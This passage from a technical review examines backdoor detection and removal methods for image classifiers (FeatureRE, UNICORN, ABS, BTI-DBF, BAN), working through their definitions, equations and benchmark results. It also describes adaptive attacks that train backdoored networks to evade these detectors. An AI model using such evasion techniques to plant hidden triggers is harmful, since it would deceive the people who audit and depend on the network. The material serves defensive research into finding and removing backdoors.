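In a small test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FeatureRE found four of five backdoored networks and flagged none of five clean ones. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lowest for the clean-label attack, at 85%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this attack mixes the trigger's features with ordinary ones.

Cutting the network later raised the average accuracy, from 86.5% at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.75% at the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers separating features better. Another possible reason is that a cut closer to the output makes it easier to find a few activations that produce the target label.

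To remove a backdoor, FeatureRE reverses the sign of every masked activation before passing the vector to g. This lowered the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.6 points. The average covers warping triggers on three datasets, plus filter and input-dependent triggers on CIFAR-10, but no patch triggers.

This is better evidence than the plots, because it intervenes on the network. The backdoor depended on the masked neurons, and ordinary classification hardly did. Against warping on CIFAR-10, a mask covering 1% of the layer left an attack success rate of 57.75%, while one covering 2% left 0.50%, so the trigger's effect was spread over many neurons. But the intervention doesn't test whether the masked activations are constant, because reversing their signs might work just as well if they varied widely from one triggered picture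 to the next.

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the trigger's features to depend on the ordinary ones. Detection accuracy dropped to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on an even mix of clean and backdoored networks. The attack success rate was 93.67%, compared with 99.98% for an ordinary patch backdoor, and clean accuracy was 87.36%, compared with 94.34%. Wang and colleagues take these declines as evidence that a good backdoor needs the separation. The drop in clean accuracy is noticeable, but a trigger that works 94% of the time is still a serious backdoor.

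### Later tests

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the American research programme that funded FeatureRE, repeats the 2022 figures of 93% and 0.26%. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had less success with the method when they ran it on new backdoored networks, 20 for each attack and architecture. The table compares their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with the original ones.

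| Trigger | Backdoors found, Wang and colleagues | Backdoors found, Xu and colleagues | Attack success rate after removal, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 99.79% |
| Blended image | not tested | 20 of 20 | 39.28% |
| Warping | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.03% |
| Input-dependent | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.00% |
| Colour quantisation | not tested | 12 of 20 | 98.13% |

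The average attack success rate after removal was 47.45%, compared with 0.26% in the original paper. Results for warping and input-dependent triggers were again excellent, and the failures were on triggers that the original average left out. Across three architectures, FeatureRE classified 72.5% of the networks correctly and flagged two to five of every 20 clean ones as backdoored. Neural Cleanse, which is three years older, found all 20 patch backdoors in the ResNet18 networks. Xu and colleagues were presenting a rival method and ran the removal with FeatureRE's default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

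Their explanation is that FeatureRE relies on prominent trigger features, which patches don't produce. They split the activations into a part that supports correct classification and a remainder, then gave the classifier head only the remainder. The resulting error was 0.26 for patches, 2.34 for warping and 2.80 for colour quantisation, so the patch's effect was much harder to isolate. The explanation fits the patch results but not all the others. Blended images had an error of only 0.20, yet FeatureRE found all 20 of those backdoors. Colour quantisation had the highest error, but FeatureRE failed to remove it.

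Other work suggests that the separation between trigger and ordinary features varies from attack to attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a study that found existing defences weakest against attacks with low "orthogonality" or low "linearity". *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) explains that orthogonality here concerns gradients, the weight changes that training makes for the backdoor task and for ordinary classification. The study therefore supports the idea that a network can learn the two tasks more or less independently, but it doesn't test for a hyperplane in the activations.

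### Clean classes lie near hyperplanes too

Lying on a hyperplane is not enough to define a trigger, because any n points in an n-dimensional space lie on some hyperplane. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of frogs and the ResNet18 layer has 8,192 activations, so the activation vectors of all the clean frog pictures lie exactly on a hyperplane, whatever the network has learned.

A hyperplane found this way may not fit new frogs, but there is reason to expect others that do. Late in training, the activation vectors of each class tend to gather around their class mean, which researchers call neural collapse. If every vector of a class is within a distance r of the mean μ, then

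|u·z − u·μ| ≤ r

for every unit direction u. A tightly packed class therefore lies near a hyperplane in every direction one might choose. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found that clean networks collapse at least as much as backdoored ones on every measure it used, so tight packing is no sign of a backdoor.

FeatureRE's condition is stricter, since the neurons in its mask must have nearly constant activations. Clean classes can also meet this condition. If some neurons output zero for every frog image, the activations selected by a mask over those neurons have a standard deviation of zero on frogs.

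Triggered inputs seem to be packed more tightly than clean ones. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) measured the activations just before the final layer of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. The triggered pictures had a spread of 0.9 to 1.7, depending on their original class, while the clean classes had spreads of 1.8 to 2.6. But the means of the triggered groups were only 1.1 to 1.9 away from the mean of the clean target class, which had a spread of 2.2. The other clean classes were 5.1 to 6.2 away. So a hyperplane through the triggered inputs will often pass close to clean pictures of the target class too. Some direction may still separate them, since these spreads combine the variation in all directions, but we can't tell which one from the tight packing alone.

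The splice test is more specific than the hyperplane. If 5% of a truck image's activations are replaced with typical frog values, they may not outweigh the other 95%, which still represent a truck. A planted trigger has to outweigh them. Wang and colleagues had one false alarm among 20 clean networks in each of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, which suggests that ordinary classes seldom pass the test, but that count comes from the full system, which includes a separate test for universal adversarial patterns.

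## UNICORN: the trigger as a compromised direction

FeatureRE describes a trigger by the values of individual neurons, so it can't describe an effect that is constant only along a combination of them. The central formal idea of UNICORN, a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers, is to replace the set of neurons with a single unit direction, which can combine neurons across the whole layer.

Wang and colleagues wanted to define a trigger by the network's internal activations because a search over changes to the picture can find changes that fool the network but have nothing to do with the planted backdoor. They looked for something that happens inside the network whenever a backdoor works, so that the search could reject changes that don't produce it. They propose that the trigger moves the activations mainly along one direction, that triggered inputs end up at about the same value along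 it, and that this value alone decides the label. Some of the printed formulas don't work as written, and some of those can be repaired in more than one way.

### The four definitions

The paper's first definition describes how a trigger changes the picture. Definitions 2 to 5, in the appendix, cover the inside of the network with terms that are already familiar: the sub-models h and g (Definition 2), the activation vector A = h(x) (Definition 3) and a unit vector u with |u| = 1 (Definition 4). Definition 5 gives the projection length a new notation,

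u(x) = (h(x)·u)/|u|.

The definitions need to either divide by |u| or require |u| to be 1. Without either, doubling u would double every projection length, so no vector could have the largest one. When |u| is 1, dividing by it changes nothing.

### The direction of largest change

Wang and colleagues call the direction most sensitive to the trigger the compromised direction, u_c. Their Equation 1 reads

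u_c = max_u ‖u(x̃) − u(x)‖, x ∈ X,

where X is the set of clean inputs. A maximum is a number, such as 5, whereas u_c has to be the direction that produces it. Mathematicians write argmax for this, and the paper clearly means it.

It is less clear how to combine different pictures. For a single picture, the change is largest when u points along the shift from h(x) to h(x̃). Suppose the trigger shifts the activations of one picture by (4, 0) and those of another by (0, 3). The direction with the largest average change is (0.8, 0.6). The direction with the largest average squared change is (1, 0), which ignores the second picture entirely. If the aim is to make the smaller of the two changes as large as possible, the answer is (0.6, 0.8). The printed formula is compatible with all of these. Taking the average adds the least to it:

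u_c = the unit vector u that maximises the average of |u·h(x̃) − u·h(x)| over X.

This measures how far the activations move, not how much the movement affects g's output. If a trigger changes one neuron by 10 and another by 1, u_c lies close to the first neuron's axis, even if the classifier head's output depends only on the second neuron.

### Splitting the activation vector

The paper next divides the activation vector into a compromised part and a benign part, A = A_c + A_b. A_c lies along u_c. A_b lies along a direction u_b that varies with the ordinary content of the picture but hardly reacts to the trigger, which means that

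‖u_b(x̃) − u_b(x)‖ < τ

for some threshold τ.

Read literally, this leaves only two directions. The sum of a vector along u_c and a vector along u_b always lies in one two-dimensional plane, whereas the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 has 8,192 dimensions on CIFAR-10. The natural repair is to let A_b be everything that A_c leaves over:

A_c = (u_c·h(x)) u_c

A_b = h(x) − A_c.

The triggered picture has the activation vector (2, 1, 5). If u_c is (0, 0, 1), then A_c = (0, 0, 5) and A_b = (2, 1, 0). If u_c is the tilted direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection length is 5.2, so A_c = (3.12, 0, 4.16) and A_b = (−1.12, 1, 0.84). In both cases, A_c and A_b are perpendicular and add up to the original vector. Equation 1 doesn't determine the sign of u_c, but this doesn't matter because u_c appears twice in the formula for A_c, so the signs cancel and both parts stay the same.

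Any vector can be split this way along any direction, so the split exists in every network, with or without a backdoor. The threshold τ makes the split informative. Under the repaired reading, every direction at right angles to u_c counts as benign, and the trigger must change the projection along each of them by less than τ. The largest of these changes equals the length of the part of the shift that doesn't lie along u_c, so that length must be less than τ. For example, if the shift is (1, 0, 5) and u_c is (0, 0, 1), that part is (1, 0, 0), so τ must be greater than 1.

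That condition is hard to meet in a large layer. A leftover of only 0.05 in each of 8,192 activations has a length of about 4.5. Wang and colleagues don't give τ a value, and no one value could suit every network, because the scale of the activations differs so much between networks. A usable τ would have to be set relative to the change along u_c or to the natural variation in the layer.

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts with the benign part instead. The method searches for a mask over the activations such that g labels clean pictures correctly from the masked activations and wrongly from the rest. The activations outside the mask are treated as the backdoor's. Unlike Equation 1, this doesn't require triggered pictures, and it doesn't require the target label either. But a clean network also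 has activations that don't help with classification, so finding such a mask doesn't show that there is a backdoor.

### A shared value for triggered inputs

Equation 2 describes where triggered inputs end up:

x ∈ F(X) ⟹ A_c = u_c(x) ≈ S.

F is the function that adds the trigger, so F(X) is the set of triggered inputs, and the paper calls S the backdoor vector. By Definition 5, however, u_c(x) is a number, while A_c and S are vectors. The repaired formula for A_c removes the conflict. If S = s·u_c for some number s, Equation 2 becomes

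u_c·h(x̃) ≈ s

for every triggered input x̃. In the earlier example of a triggered ship at (2, 1, 5) and a triggered frog at (0, 4, 5), s is 5 and S is (0, 0, 5). This is FeatureRE's hyperplane again, now with a general direction.

Equation 2 doesn't follow from Equation 1, because one concerns the value after the trigger is added and the other the change. Suppose two clean pictures have projection lengths of 0 and 10 along u_c. If a trigger adds 20 to both, they become 20 and 30, so the change is large but the values still differ. If a trigger instead sets both to 5, the values match, but one projection has risen and the other has fallen. The definition of a backdoor allows both kinds of trigger.

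The paper doesn't specify how close "≈" has to be. The implication holds in only one direction, so a clean picture may also have a projection near s.

### Corollary 1

The main claim is Corollary 1: when A_c is close to S, the network outputs the target label whatever A_b is. In symbols,

∀A_b, A_c ≈ S ⟹ g(A_c, A_b) = y_t.

Since g takes a single vector, g(A_c, A_b) has to mean g(A_c + A_b).

A small classifier head shows how this can happen. It receives three activations, a₁, a₂ and a₃, gives the target label the score 4a₃ and a rival label the score a₁ + a₂, and picks the label with the higher score. On real inputs, a₁ + a₂ is never more than 10.

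| Activations | Target score | Rival score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), clean | 0 | 3 | rival |
| (2, 1, 5), same picture with the trigger | 20 | 3 | target |
| (6, 4, 5), trigger on the picture with the strongest rival score | 20 | 10 | target |
| (6, 4, 2), same picture with a weaker response to the trigger | 8 | 10 | rival |

When a₃ exceeds 2.5, the target score exceeds 10 and the network always predicts the target label. The direction is (0, 0, 1), the benign part is (a₁, a₂, 0), and a trigger that sets a₃ to 5 comfortably satisfies the corollary.

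The corollary is plausible only for benign parts that real pictures can produce, so "whatever A_b is" needs that limit. The vector (15, 10, 5), for example, has a rival score of 25 and would defeat the trigger, but no real picture produces it. This head also doesn't need triggered inputs to share a value of a₃, because 3 or 50 would work as well as 5.

The rival label has a similar shortcut, since an a₁ of 100 would outweigh any a₃ below 25. In a network whose head is a single linear layer, moving the activations far enough in a suitable direction can usually force any label. A backdoor is distinctive because a small, fixed change to the picture moves them that far.

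### Why the corollary is an empirical claim

Wang and colleagues base their corollary on what makes an attack successful, rather than deriving it from a proved result. High accuracy on clean pictures means that the network extracts ordinary features well, so different content produces different benign parts. A high attack success rate means that the network outputs the target label once it recognises the trigger, regardless of the content. They conclude that the compromised part alone determines the label when the trigger is present.

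The argument is valid if the trigger leaves A_b unchanged and always sets A_c to exactly S. The activations of a triggered picture are then S plus the benign part of the clean picture, so if the attack works on every picture in a set, the corollary holds for the benign part of each one. But real triggers meet these conditions only approximately, and a successful attack shows only that g outputs the target label for the combinations of A_c and A_b that triggered pictures produce.

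Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, where a₁ is the rival label's score and a₂ is the target label's score. Two clean pictures have the activations (1, 0) and (7, 0), and the trigger changes both to (4, 5). The attack works on both pictures, since the target's score of 5 is higher than the rival's 4. The shifts are (3, 5) and (−3, 5), so the direction of largest average change, u_c, is (0, 1), and both triggered pictures have a projection length of exactly 5. Adding the compromised part, (0, 5), to the benign part of the second clean picture, (7, 0), gives (7, 5), and the rival label wins. The backdoor works partly by lowering a₁ in the second picture, but u_c does not capture that effect because the trigger raises a₁ by the same amount in the first picture and the two changes cancel in the average.

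A τ below 3 would rule this example out. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether real backdoors resemble it.

### Swapping the benign part

Wang and colleagues ran one such experiment on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger. They computed A_c and A_b, perturbed A_b using 100 randomly chosen clean inputs, and passed the results through g. The network still output the target label 95.32% of the time.

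The paper describes the perturbation only briefly. Presumably the perturbation replaced the benign part of a triggered picture with the benign parts of clean ones, as UNICORN's search does. If so, the experiment tests the right thing, because g then receives combinations that ordinary triggered pictures may not contain. The two-neuron backdoor would score only 50% on this test despite its perfect attack success rate.

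Nearly one combination in twenty failed, so the benign part still had some influence. The success rate may also be slightly inflated. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so about ten of 100 random clean inputs would already belong to the target class and might produce the target label without the trigger. Even if all of these succeeded, excluding them would lower the rate only to about 94.8%.

The amount of the activation vector that Wang and colleagues kept matters more. Equation 1 defines a single direction, but UNICORN's search uses a mask that may cover 10% of the layer, or about 819 activations in this network. The paper states only that the calculation followed the definitions of A_c and A_b. Keeping 819 activations from a triggered picture preserves far more information than keeping one projection length. If the test used a mask, its result is therefore weaker evidence for a single compromised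 direction.

The test also lacks a comparison. One could move an equally large part of a clean frog's activations into pictures of trucks and count how often the network outputs "frog". The backdoor would look special if that rate were near 20%, but not if it were near 95%, since ordinary classes would then behave in much the same way. Repeating the test with a random direction or mask would show how much the result depends on choosing u_c correctly.

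One network with one trigger can show that a backdoor of this kind exists, but not that every successful backdoor is like it. Testing more pictures on the same network wouldn't help, because a network trained from other starting weights might have a different internal response to the trigger. A patch is also an unfortunate choice, since the older mask-and-pattern definition already handles patches. The reason for looking inside the network is to cover warping, filters and colour quantisation, and the paper reports no swap test for any of them. Its benchmark results indirectly support Corollary 1 for those triggers, because the search that assumes it recovers working triggers for them too.

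### Compromised neurons

Wang and colleagues also draw on an earlier finding about single neurons. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) scanned networks for backdoors with a method modelled on electrical brain stimulation. They ran a network on a clean picture, varied one neuron in a layer while holding the others at their observed values, and recorded the score of every label. They call a neuron compromised if an activation within a certain range is the main reason the network outputs the target label.

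UNICORN's illustration has two neurons, α and β, and a backdoor for the label "car". On a clean picture, α is 20 and β is 0. The trigger raises α to 70, and the score for "car" rises from 0.1 to 1.2. The score is high whenever α is around 70, whatever β is, so it forms a ridge across the plane when plotted over the two activations. The score for a label without a backdoor forms a hill in one place. This example is Corollary 1 with u_c along the α axis and s = 70.

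On a ridge, the score falls again when α goes well above 70, so triggered inputs need to share a value. The three-neuron head above has no such peak, because its target score keeps rising with a₃. A ridge requires further non-linear processing after the cut, so Equation 2 is more likely to matter when the cut is early in the network.

In the first stage of the scan, Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron could raise each label's score. They kept the smallest rise across all the clean pictures, so a neuron had to work on every picture to rank highly, and they favoured neurons that raised one label much more than any other. In the second stage, they took the ten best candidates and searched for a small change to the picture that would activate the neuron strongly while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. If the change made the network give other pictures the same label, they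 treated it as a sign of a backdoor.

The second stage is necessary because some neurons have a dangerous range that no input reaches. In a backdoored digit classifier, an ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar response curves. But no input raised the ordinary neuron's activation above 1.8, which had no effect on the label, while a triggered input raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

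Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored networks, using only one clean picture per label. The triggers included patches, faint perturbations and two image filters. The recovered changes worked on at least 90% of pictures in every group of networks but one, where they worked on 77%. The average number of compromised candidates ranged from 2 to 8 out of ten, depending on the architecture and dataset.

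This covers far more networks than the swap test, but it is less direct. The percentages are for pictures carrying the recovered change, so they don't measure how often setting one neuron by hand would produce the target label. The change may affect other neurons too, since the search discourages this but doesn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also assume that one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor, and they warn that a more sophisticated attack could require several neurons to act together. Wang and colleagues avoid this assumption, since u_c can combine any number of neurons.

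Liu and colleagues found that a trigger recovered from any one of the compromised neurons could control the label. But if five neurons can each switch the backdoor on, silencing one leaves four that still can. Corollary 1 concerns only switching the backdoor on, so a direction can satisfy it without carrying the whole backdoor. In FeatureRE's removal experiment, a warping attack still worked more than half the time when the mask covered too few neurons.

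### Strong ordinary features and small shifts

A feature that overrides the rest of the picture can arise without an attacker. Liu and colleagues scanned 144 clean networks, and for some of the CIFAR-10 classifiers they recovered "triggers" that worked on 80% of pictures. Two of these patterns resembled antlers and made the classifier label pictures as deer. Most clean networks scored lower, and within each dataset the scores of clean and backdoored networks didn't overlap in the main tests. But the highest-scoring clean networks came fairly close to satisfying Corollary 1 with a feature they had learned from unpoisoned data.

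An attacker can also partly hide a working backdoor from Equation 1. Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with an extra penalty on the largest difference between the activations of clean and triggered inputs. In two of three architectures, they reduced this penalty almost to zero before clean accuracy dropped by more than 3 points, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Later layers can evidently amplify a very small shift. Such a network still has a direction of largest change, but the change along it may be smaller than ordinary variation between pictures. ABS still detected all the networks trained to evade it, though Liu and colleagues had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of 10.

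### Backdoors that need the benign part

Some successful backdoors violate Corollary 1 by design. In an all-to-all attack, which Xu and colleagues trace back to *BadNets*, the attacker's label depends on the true one. A triggered plane is classified as a car, a triggered car as a bird, and so on. The head needs information about the true class to produce the attacker's label, so the benign part must affect its output. Triggered inputs may well share a value along a compromised direction, but that value alone doesn't determine the label.

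The corollary also fails for backdoors whose trigger works only on pictures from one source class, like those SCAn was designed to find. Liu and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 network, each meant to make it classify pictures of one class as the next, and their method found nine of them. But it also found a pattern in clean networks that made them classify every tested picture of one class as a deer. A change that only has to work on pictures from one class can be much weaker than one that has to work on every class, so ordinary features pass the test more easily.

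Wang and colleagues tested only backdoors with a single target label, where the corollary at least has a chance of being true.

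## UNICORN: recovering a trigger from the definition

Corollary 1 gives a search something to check inside the network: the trigger's part of the activation vector should produce the target label whatever the rest contains. The search also needs a way to write down candidate triggers, and Neural Cleanse's pixel formula can't express most filters, warps or colour quantisation. UNICORN's Definition 1 keeps the mask m and the pattern t but applies them to a translated version of the picture:

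x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t).

The function φ maps an image's pixels to another representation, and φ⁻¹ maps that representation back to pixels. The definition requires only that φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x for any image x. If φ leaves the pixels unchanged, the definition reduces to the old formula, which covers patches and blended images.

### Fitting filters, warps and quantisation

Wang and colleagues sort triggers by the representation in which the change is simple. They put patches in pixel space, filters in "signal space", warps in "feature space" and colour quantisation in "numerical space". They don't write out a φ for each family, but small examples are easy to build.

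For the black-and-white filter, let φ describe each pixel by the average of its three colour values and by how far its red and green values lie above that average. The filter keeps the average and sets the two differences to zero. For example, φ maps a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) to (85, 170, −85), and the mask turns this into (85, 0, 0). Translating back gives the grey pixel (85, 85, 85). A white pixel stays white because its differences are already zero.

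The warp that copies the second pixel in a row of three onto the first also fits. Let φ replace the first pixel by its difference from the second. The row (10, 20, 30) becomes (−10, 20, 30), the mask sets the first entry to 0, and inverting φ gives (20, 20, 30). The same m and t turn (10, 80, 30) into (80, 80, 30). The pixel formula could not produce both results with the same m and t.

For quantisation to 32 levels, φ can split each colour value into a multiple of 8 and a remainder. For example, 77 splits into 72 and 5, and setting the remainder to zero gives 72. This leaves out the dithering that the real attack adds.

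### Why the definition needs a second condition

Definition 1 is far too broad by itself. Suppose φ appends a 0 to every picture. The mask covers only that number, the pattern changes it to 1, and φ⁻¹ returns an altered picture whenever the number is 1. φ⁻¹ still undoes φ and the mask is tiny, but the alteration can be anything, including replacing every picture with a picture of a frog.

If φ must match the two representations one to one in both directions, it cannot express a trigger that swaps two neighbouring pixels. Swapping them again restores the original picture, whereas blending a value towards t a second time either moves it closer to t or leaves it there.

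So the definition describes the form of a trigger but does not distinguish triggers from other changes. Limiting visual change rules out the frog, but not the small adversarial changes that work on ordinary networks, so the search also needs the condition on activations.

### The search, term by term

Two U-Nets, P and Q, stand in for φ and φ⁻¹, so a candidate triggered picture is

x̃ = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t).

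For each label y_t in turn, UNICORN adjusts P, Q, m, t and a second mask m′ to minimise Equation 5:

ℓ(y_t, M(x̃)) + w₁‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂‖m‖ − w₃ SSIM(x̃, x) + w₄ L_dis.

- The first term is the classification error against the suspected label, with the candidate picture going through the whole network.
- The second keeps the round trip accurate, with a limit of 0.01. Without it, Q could paint the same misleading pattern onto every picture and the mask would have no role.
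- The third limits m to 10% of the translated picture. The hand-made black-and-white example masks two numbers out of every three, so P and Q have to find a more compact encoding or settle for an approximation.
- SSIM is structural similarity, a measure of visual likeness that equals 1 for identical pictures. It has to exceed 0.85. When Wang and colleagues dropped this term, the main content of the altered pictures became hard to make out.
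- L_dis is the disentanglement loss, which brings in Corollary 1.

Equation 4 states the same problem with the limits as strict constraints. In practice, the search gives each term a large weight (200, 10, 10 and 1 for w₁ to w₄) while its limit is violated and a weight of zero once the limit is met.

Equation 3 defines the disentanglement loss. With g receiving the sum of the two parts, it reads

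L_dis = ℓ(y_t, g(m′ ⊙ h(x̃) + (1 − m′) ⊙ h(x′))) + ‖m′‖,

where x′ is a different clean picture from x. Suppose a ship with the candidate trigger has the activations (2, 1, 5), a clean truck has (6, 4, 0), and m′ selects the third neuron. The classifier head then receives (6, 4, 5), which is the truck with the ship's response to the trigger. If the head still returns the target label for many such pairs, the error is low. UNICORN accepts an error below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target label.

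The mask m′ selects individual neurons, at most about 10% of the layer, so the search never learns a general unit direction. Equation 4 also requires A_c ⊥ A_b, but the mask satisfies this automatically, as in FeatureRE, so only the error on the head's output guides the search. Equation 4 takes both parts from the same picture, which would not test other pictures' benign parts, so Equation 3 must be the intended version.

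Equation 5 does not require triggered inputs to share a value along the compromised direction, although they do under Equation 2 of the paper. FeatureRE included such a requirement by limiting the standard deviation of the masked activations. UNICORN's released code may do the same, since a later paper lists a standard-deviation bound among its settings. But unlike FeatureRE, UNICORN runs its candidate images through the whole network, so a low first term means that the recovered change to the image works.

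### The results from 2023

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on eight architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with ten clean pictures per class. On new pictures, the recovered triggers produced the target label 96.37% of the time on average for pixel-space attacks, 96.55% for filters, 95.55% for warping and 93.92% for colour quantisation. UNICORN improved most on Neural Cleanse for triggers that the pixel formula can't express. For the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, UNICORN's success rate was 99.95% on warping and 99.33% on colour quantisation, compared with 61.90% and 55.83% for Neural Cleanse.

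Removing the disentanglement loss lowered the average success rate from 94.25% to 64.56% on an EfficientNetB0, another image network. Wang and colleagues conclude that the constraint is important for recovering injected triggers. But the size of the drop is odd, because the search still minimises the classification error directly and has more freedom to do so without the constraint. One explanation is overfitting, since the success rates are for unseen pictures and two U-Nets can easily fit a hundred pictures. Mixing in the activations of other pictures may help partly by preventing this. Success rates on the pictures used for the search would help test this explanation, but the paper doesn't give them.

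The constraint isn't enough without the translation. Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse raised the success rate on the 1977 filter only from 63.63% to 70.35%.

UNICORN classifies a network as backdoored if the trigger it recovers for any label succeeds more than 90% of the time. On 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet18 networks per attack, it was correct for 95.0% of networks with patches, 97.5% with the 1977 filter and 92.5% with warping, compared with 95.0%, 52.5% and 67.5% for Neural Cleanse. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. The fixed threshold might cause more misses on other architectures, where the trigger recovered for the true target label sometimes succeeded less than 90% of the time. The lowest rate was 82.29%, for colour quantisation on a MobileNetV2.

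### What a high success rate leaves open

A high success rate doesn't show that the search found the attacker's trigger, because the search optimises for that rate. In an experiment on a backdoored encoder, a feature extractor that others build classifiers on, the recovered trigger for "airplane" worked 99.92% of the time and the planted one 98.92%. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the optimisation, and add that a backdoor often responds to changes that are merely similar to the planted trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes related evidence from another project, GRASP, that a backdoored network's behaviour often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the backdoor easier for a gradient-based search to find.

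A more serious possibility is that the recovered trigger is unrelated to any backdoor. In the BAN experiments, Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues found that UNICORN's default settings produced working triggers for every network, including the clean ones. After they adjusted the thresholds, UNICORN still flagged 20 of 60 clean networks across three architectures. Wang and colleagues had reported one false alarm among 20. The difference could come from how the networks were trained or from the settings, but either way a 95% success rate means little without the same search's success rate on clean networks.

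Wang and colleagues also compared the activations that the recovered and planted triggers produce. They used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On the EfficientNetB0, the similarity was 0.88 for patches, 0.80 for warping, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for colour quantisation. These values correspond to angles of about 28 to 46 degrees.

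This is better evidence than the success rate because the search doesn't use the true trigger. But the paper gives no baseline for comparison. Activations at this depth are mostly positive, so even unrelated pictures tend to have a similarity well above zero, and two pictures that the network gives the same label may have a high similarity. A trigger that pushes pictures towards the target class in some other way could therefore have a fairly high similarity too.

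The most useful figures come from varying the disentanglement threshold. When Wang and colleagues loosened it from 0.5 to 10, which nearly removes the constraint, the similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.56 for patches and from 0.80 to 0.55 for warping. This drop supports their claim that the condition on activations steers the search towards the planted trigger. It doesn't depend on success rates and is harder to explain by overfitting.

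### BTI-DBF: starting from clean pictures

Every method so far that rebuilds a trigger has to guess the target label first, then search again for the next label. BTI-DBF, the method of Xiong Xu and colleagues that isolates the benign part first, avoids this. Its first step learns a mask m over the activations by minimising

ℓ(y, g(m ⊙ h(x))) − ℓ(y, g((1 − m) ⊙ h(x)))

over clean pictures with their true labels y, so that only the selected activations support the correct label.

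The second step trains a generator G that turns a clean picture into a triggered one. It minimises

‖m ⊙ (h(x) − h(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (h(x) − h(G(x)))‖,

with a limit on how much G may change the picture. A good G leaves the benign activations almost as they were and moves the others as far as possible. This is close to UNICORN's description of a trigger, which has a large effect along the compromised direction and little elsewhere. But the target label appears in neither step. One reads it off afterwards, as the label that the network gives most often to the generated pictures.

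Xu and colleagues argue that the earlier methods recover the wrong triggers because they assume a particular form for the trigger's effect. They measured the distance between the activations of pictures with the recovered trigger and those of pictures with the true trigger. They also counted how often each method identified the target label, in 50 trials on ten backdoored CIFAR-10 networks per attack. Random guessing would be right in about 10% of trials.

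| Trigger | Distance: Neural Cleanse | Distance: UNICORN | Distance: BTI-DBF | Target label found: Neural Cleanse | Target label found: UNICORN | Target label found: BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.20 | 18.34 | 7.81 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 6.49 | 2.19 | 1.79 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Warping | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-dependent | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 18% | 18% | 100% |
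| Colour quantisation | 11.75 | 12.38 | 6.38 | 16% | 34% | 98% |

On patches, the triggers UNICORN recovered were more than twice as far from the real ones as those recovered by Neural Cleanse, which is four years older. UNICORN's 34% on colour quantisation also seems inconsistent with its 99.33% success rate on the same kind of attack. The two figures could both be right if UNICORN finds working triggers for many labels, because the true target then doesn't stand out.

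The distances call for some caution. On the input-dependent attack, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN came within 0.09 of the true activations but identified the wrong label in 82% of trials. Xu and colleagues noticed such cases and left them for future work. Perhaps this trigger shifts the activations so little at this layer that even a clean picture would be close. The distance between clean and triggered pictures would have been a natural baseline.

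BTI-DBF needed about 60 seconds per network, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN needed. To remove a backdoor, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on generated pictures with their correct labels, retraining the generator as the network changed. The attack success rate fell below 10% for every attack they tried on three datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points.

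### BAN: a flaw in the mask

The BAN paper, from a different group, identifies a flaw in the first step. The formula doesn't limit the size of the mask, so a mask of all ones does well on both terms. The selected part is then the full activation vector, and the error on it is as low as usual. The remainder is a vector of zeros, which gives the head no information about the input. If the head assigns equal probability to ten classes, its error is ln 10, or about 2.30. The formula rewards errors on the remainder, so this mask scores well even though it leaves the set of "backdoor features" empty.

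Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues observed this on real networks. For a patch backdoor, the unrestricted mask summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. In their detection tests on ResNet18, the original BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 networks backdoored with patches, none of 20 with blended images and 7 of 20 with warps. After they added a penalty λ|m|, it detected 18, 20 and 18 respectively. The BTI-DBF paper had reported near-perfect results on a different task, naming the target label of a network already known to be backdoored.

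The penalty makes the outcome sensitive to λ. In one example on CIFAR-10, the mask total was 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. At 0.9 the supposedly benign part had an error of 2.33, no better than guessing. BAN sets λ to 0.75, which is within the range where the mask total drops sharply. The penalty also makes one of the paper's interpretations less certain. Xu and colleagues call the features of the input-dependent attack prominent because the remainder has an error of 2.25. But the mask still totals 7,899 there, and a nearly empty remainder would give about the same error. Colour quantisation, at 2.80, is a clearer case, since an error above 2.30 means that the remainder pushes the head towards wrong answers.

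BAN itself combines the mask with a disturbance of the network's weights:

1. Multiply every neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1 (within 30% on CIFAR-10), chosen to make the network misclassify clean pictures as badly as possible.
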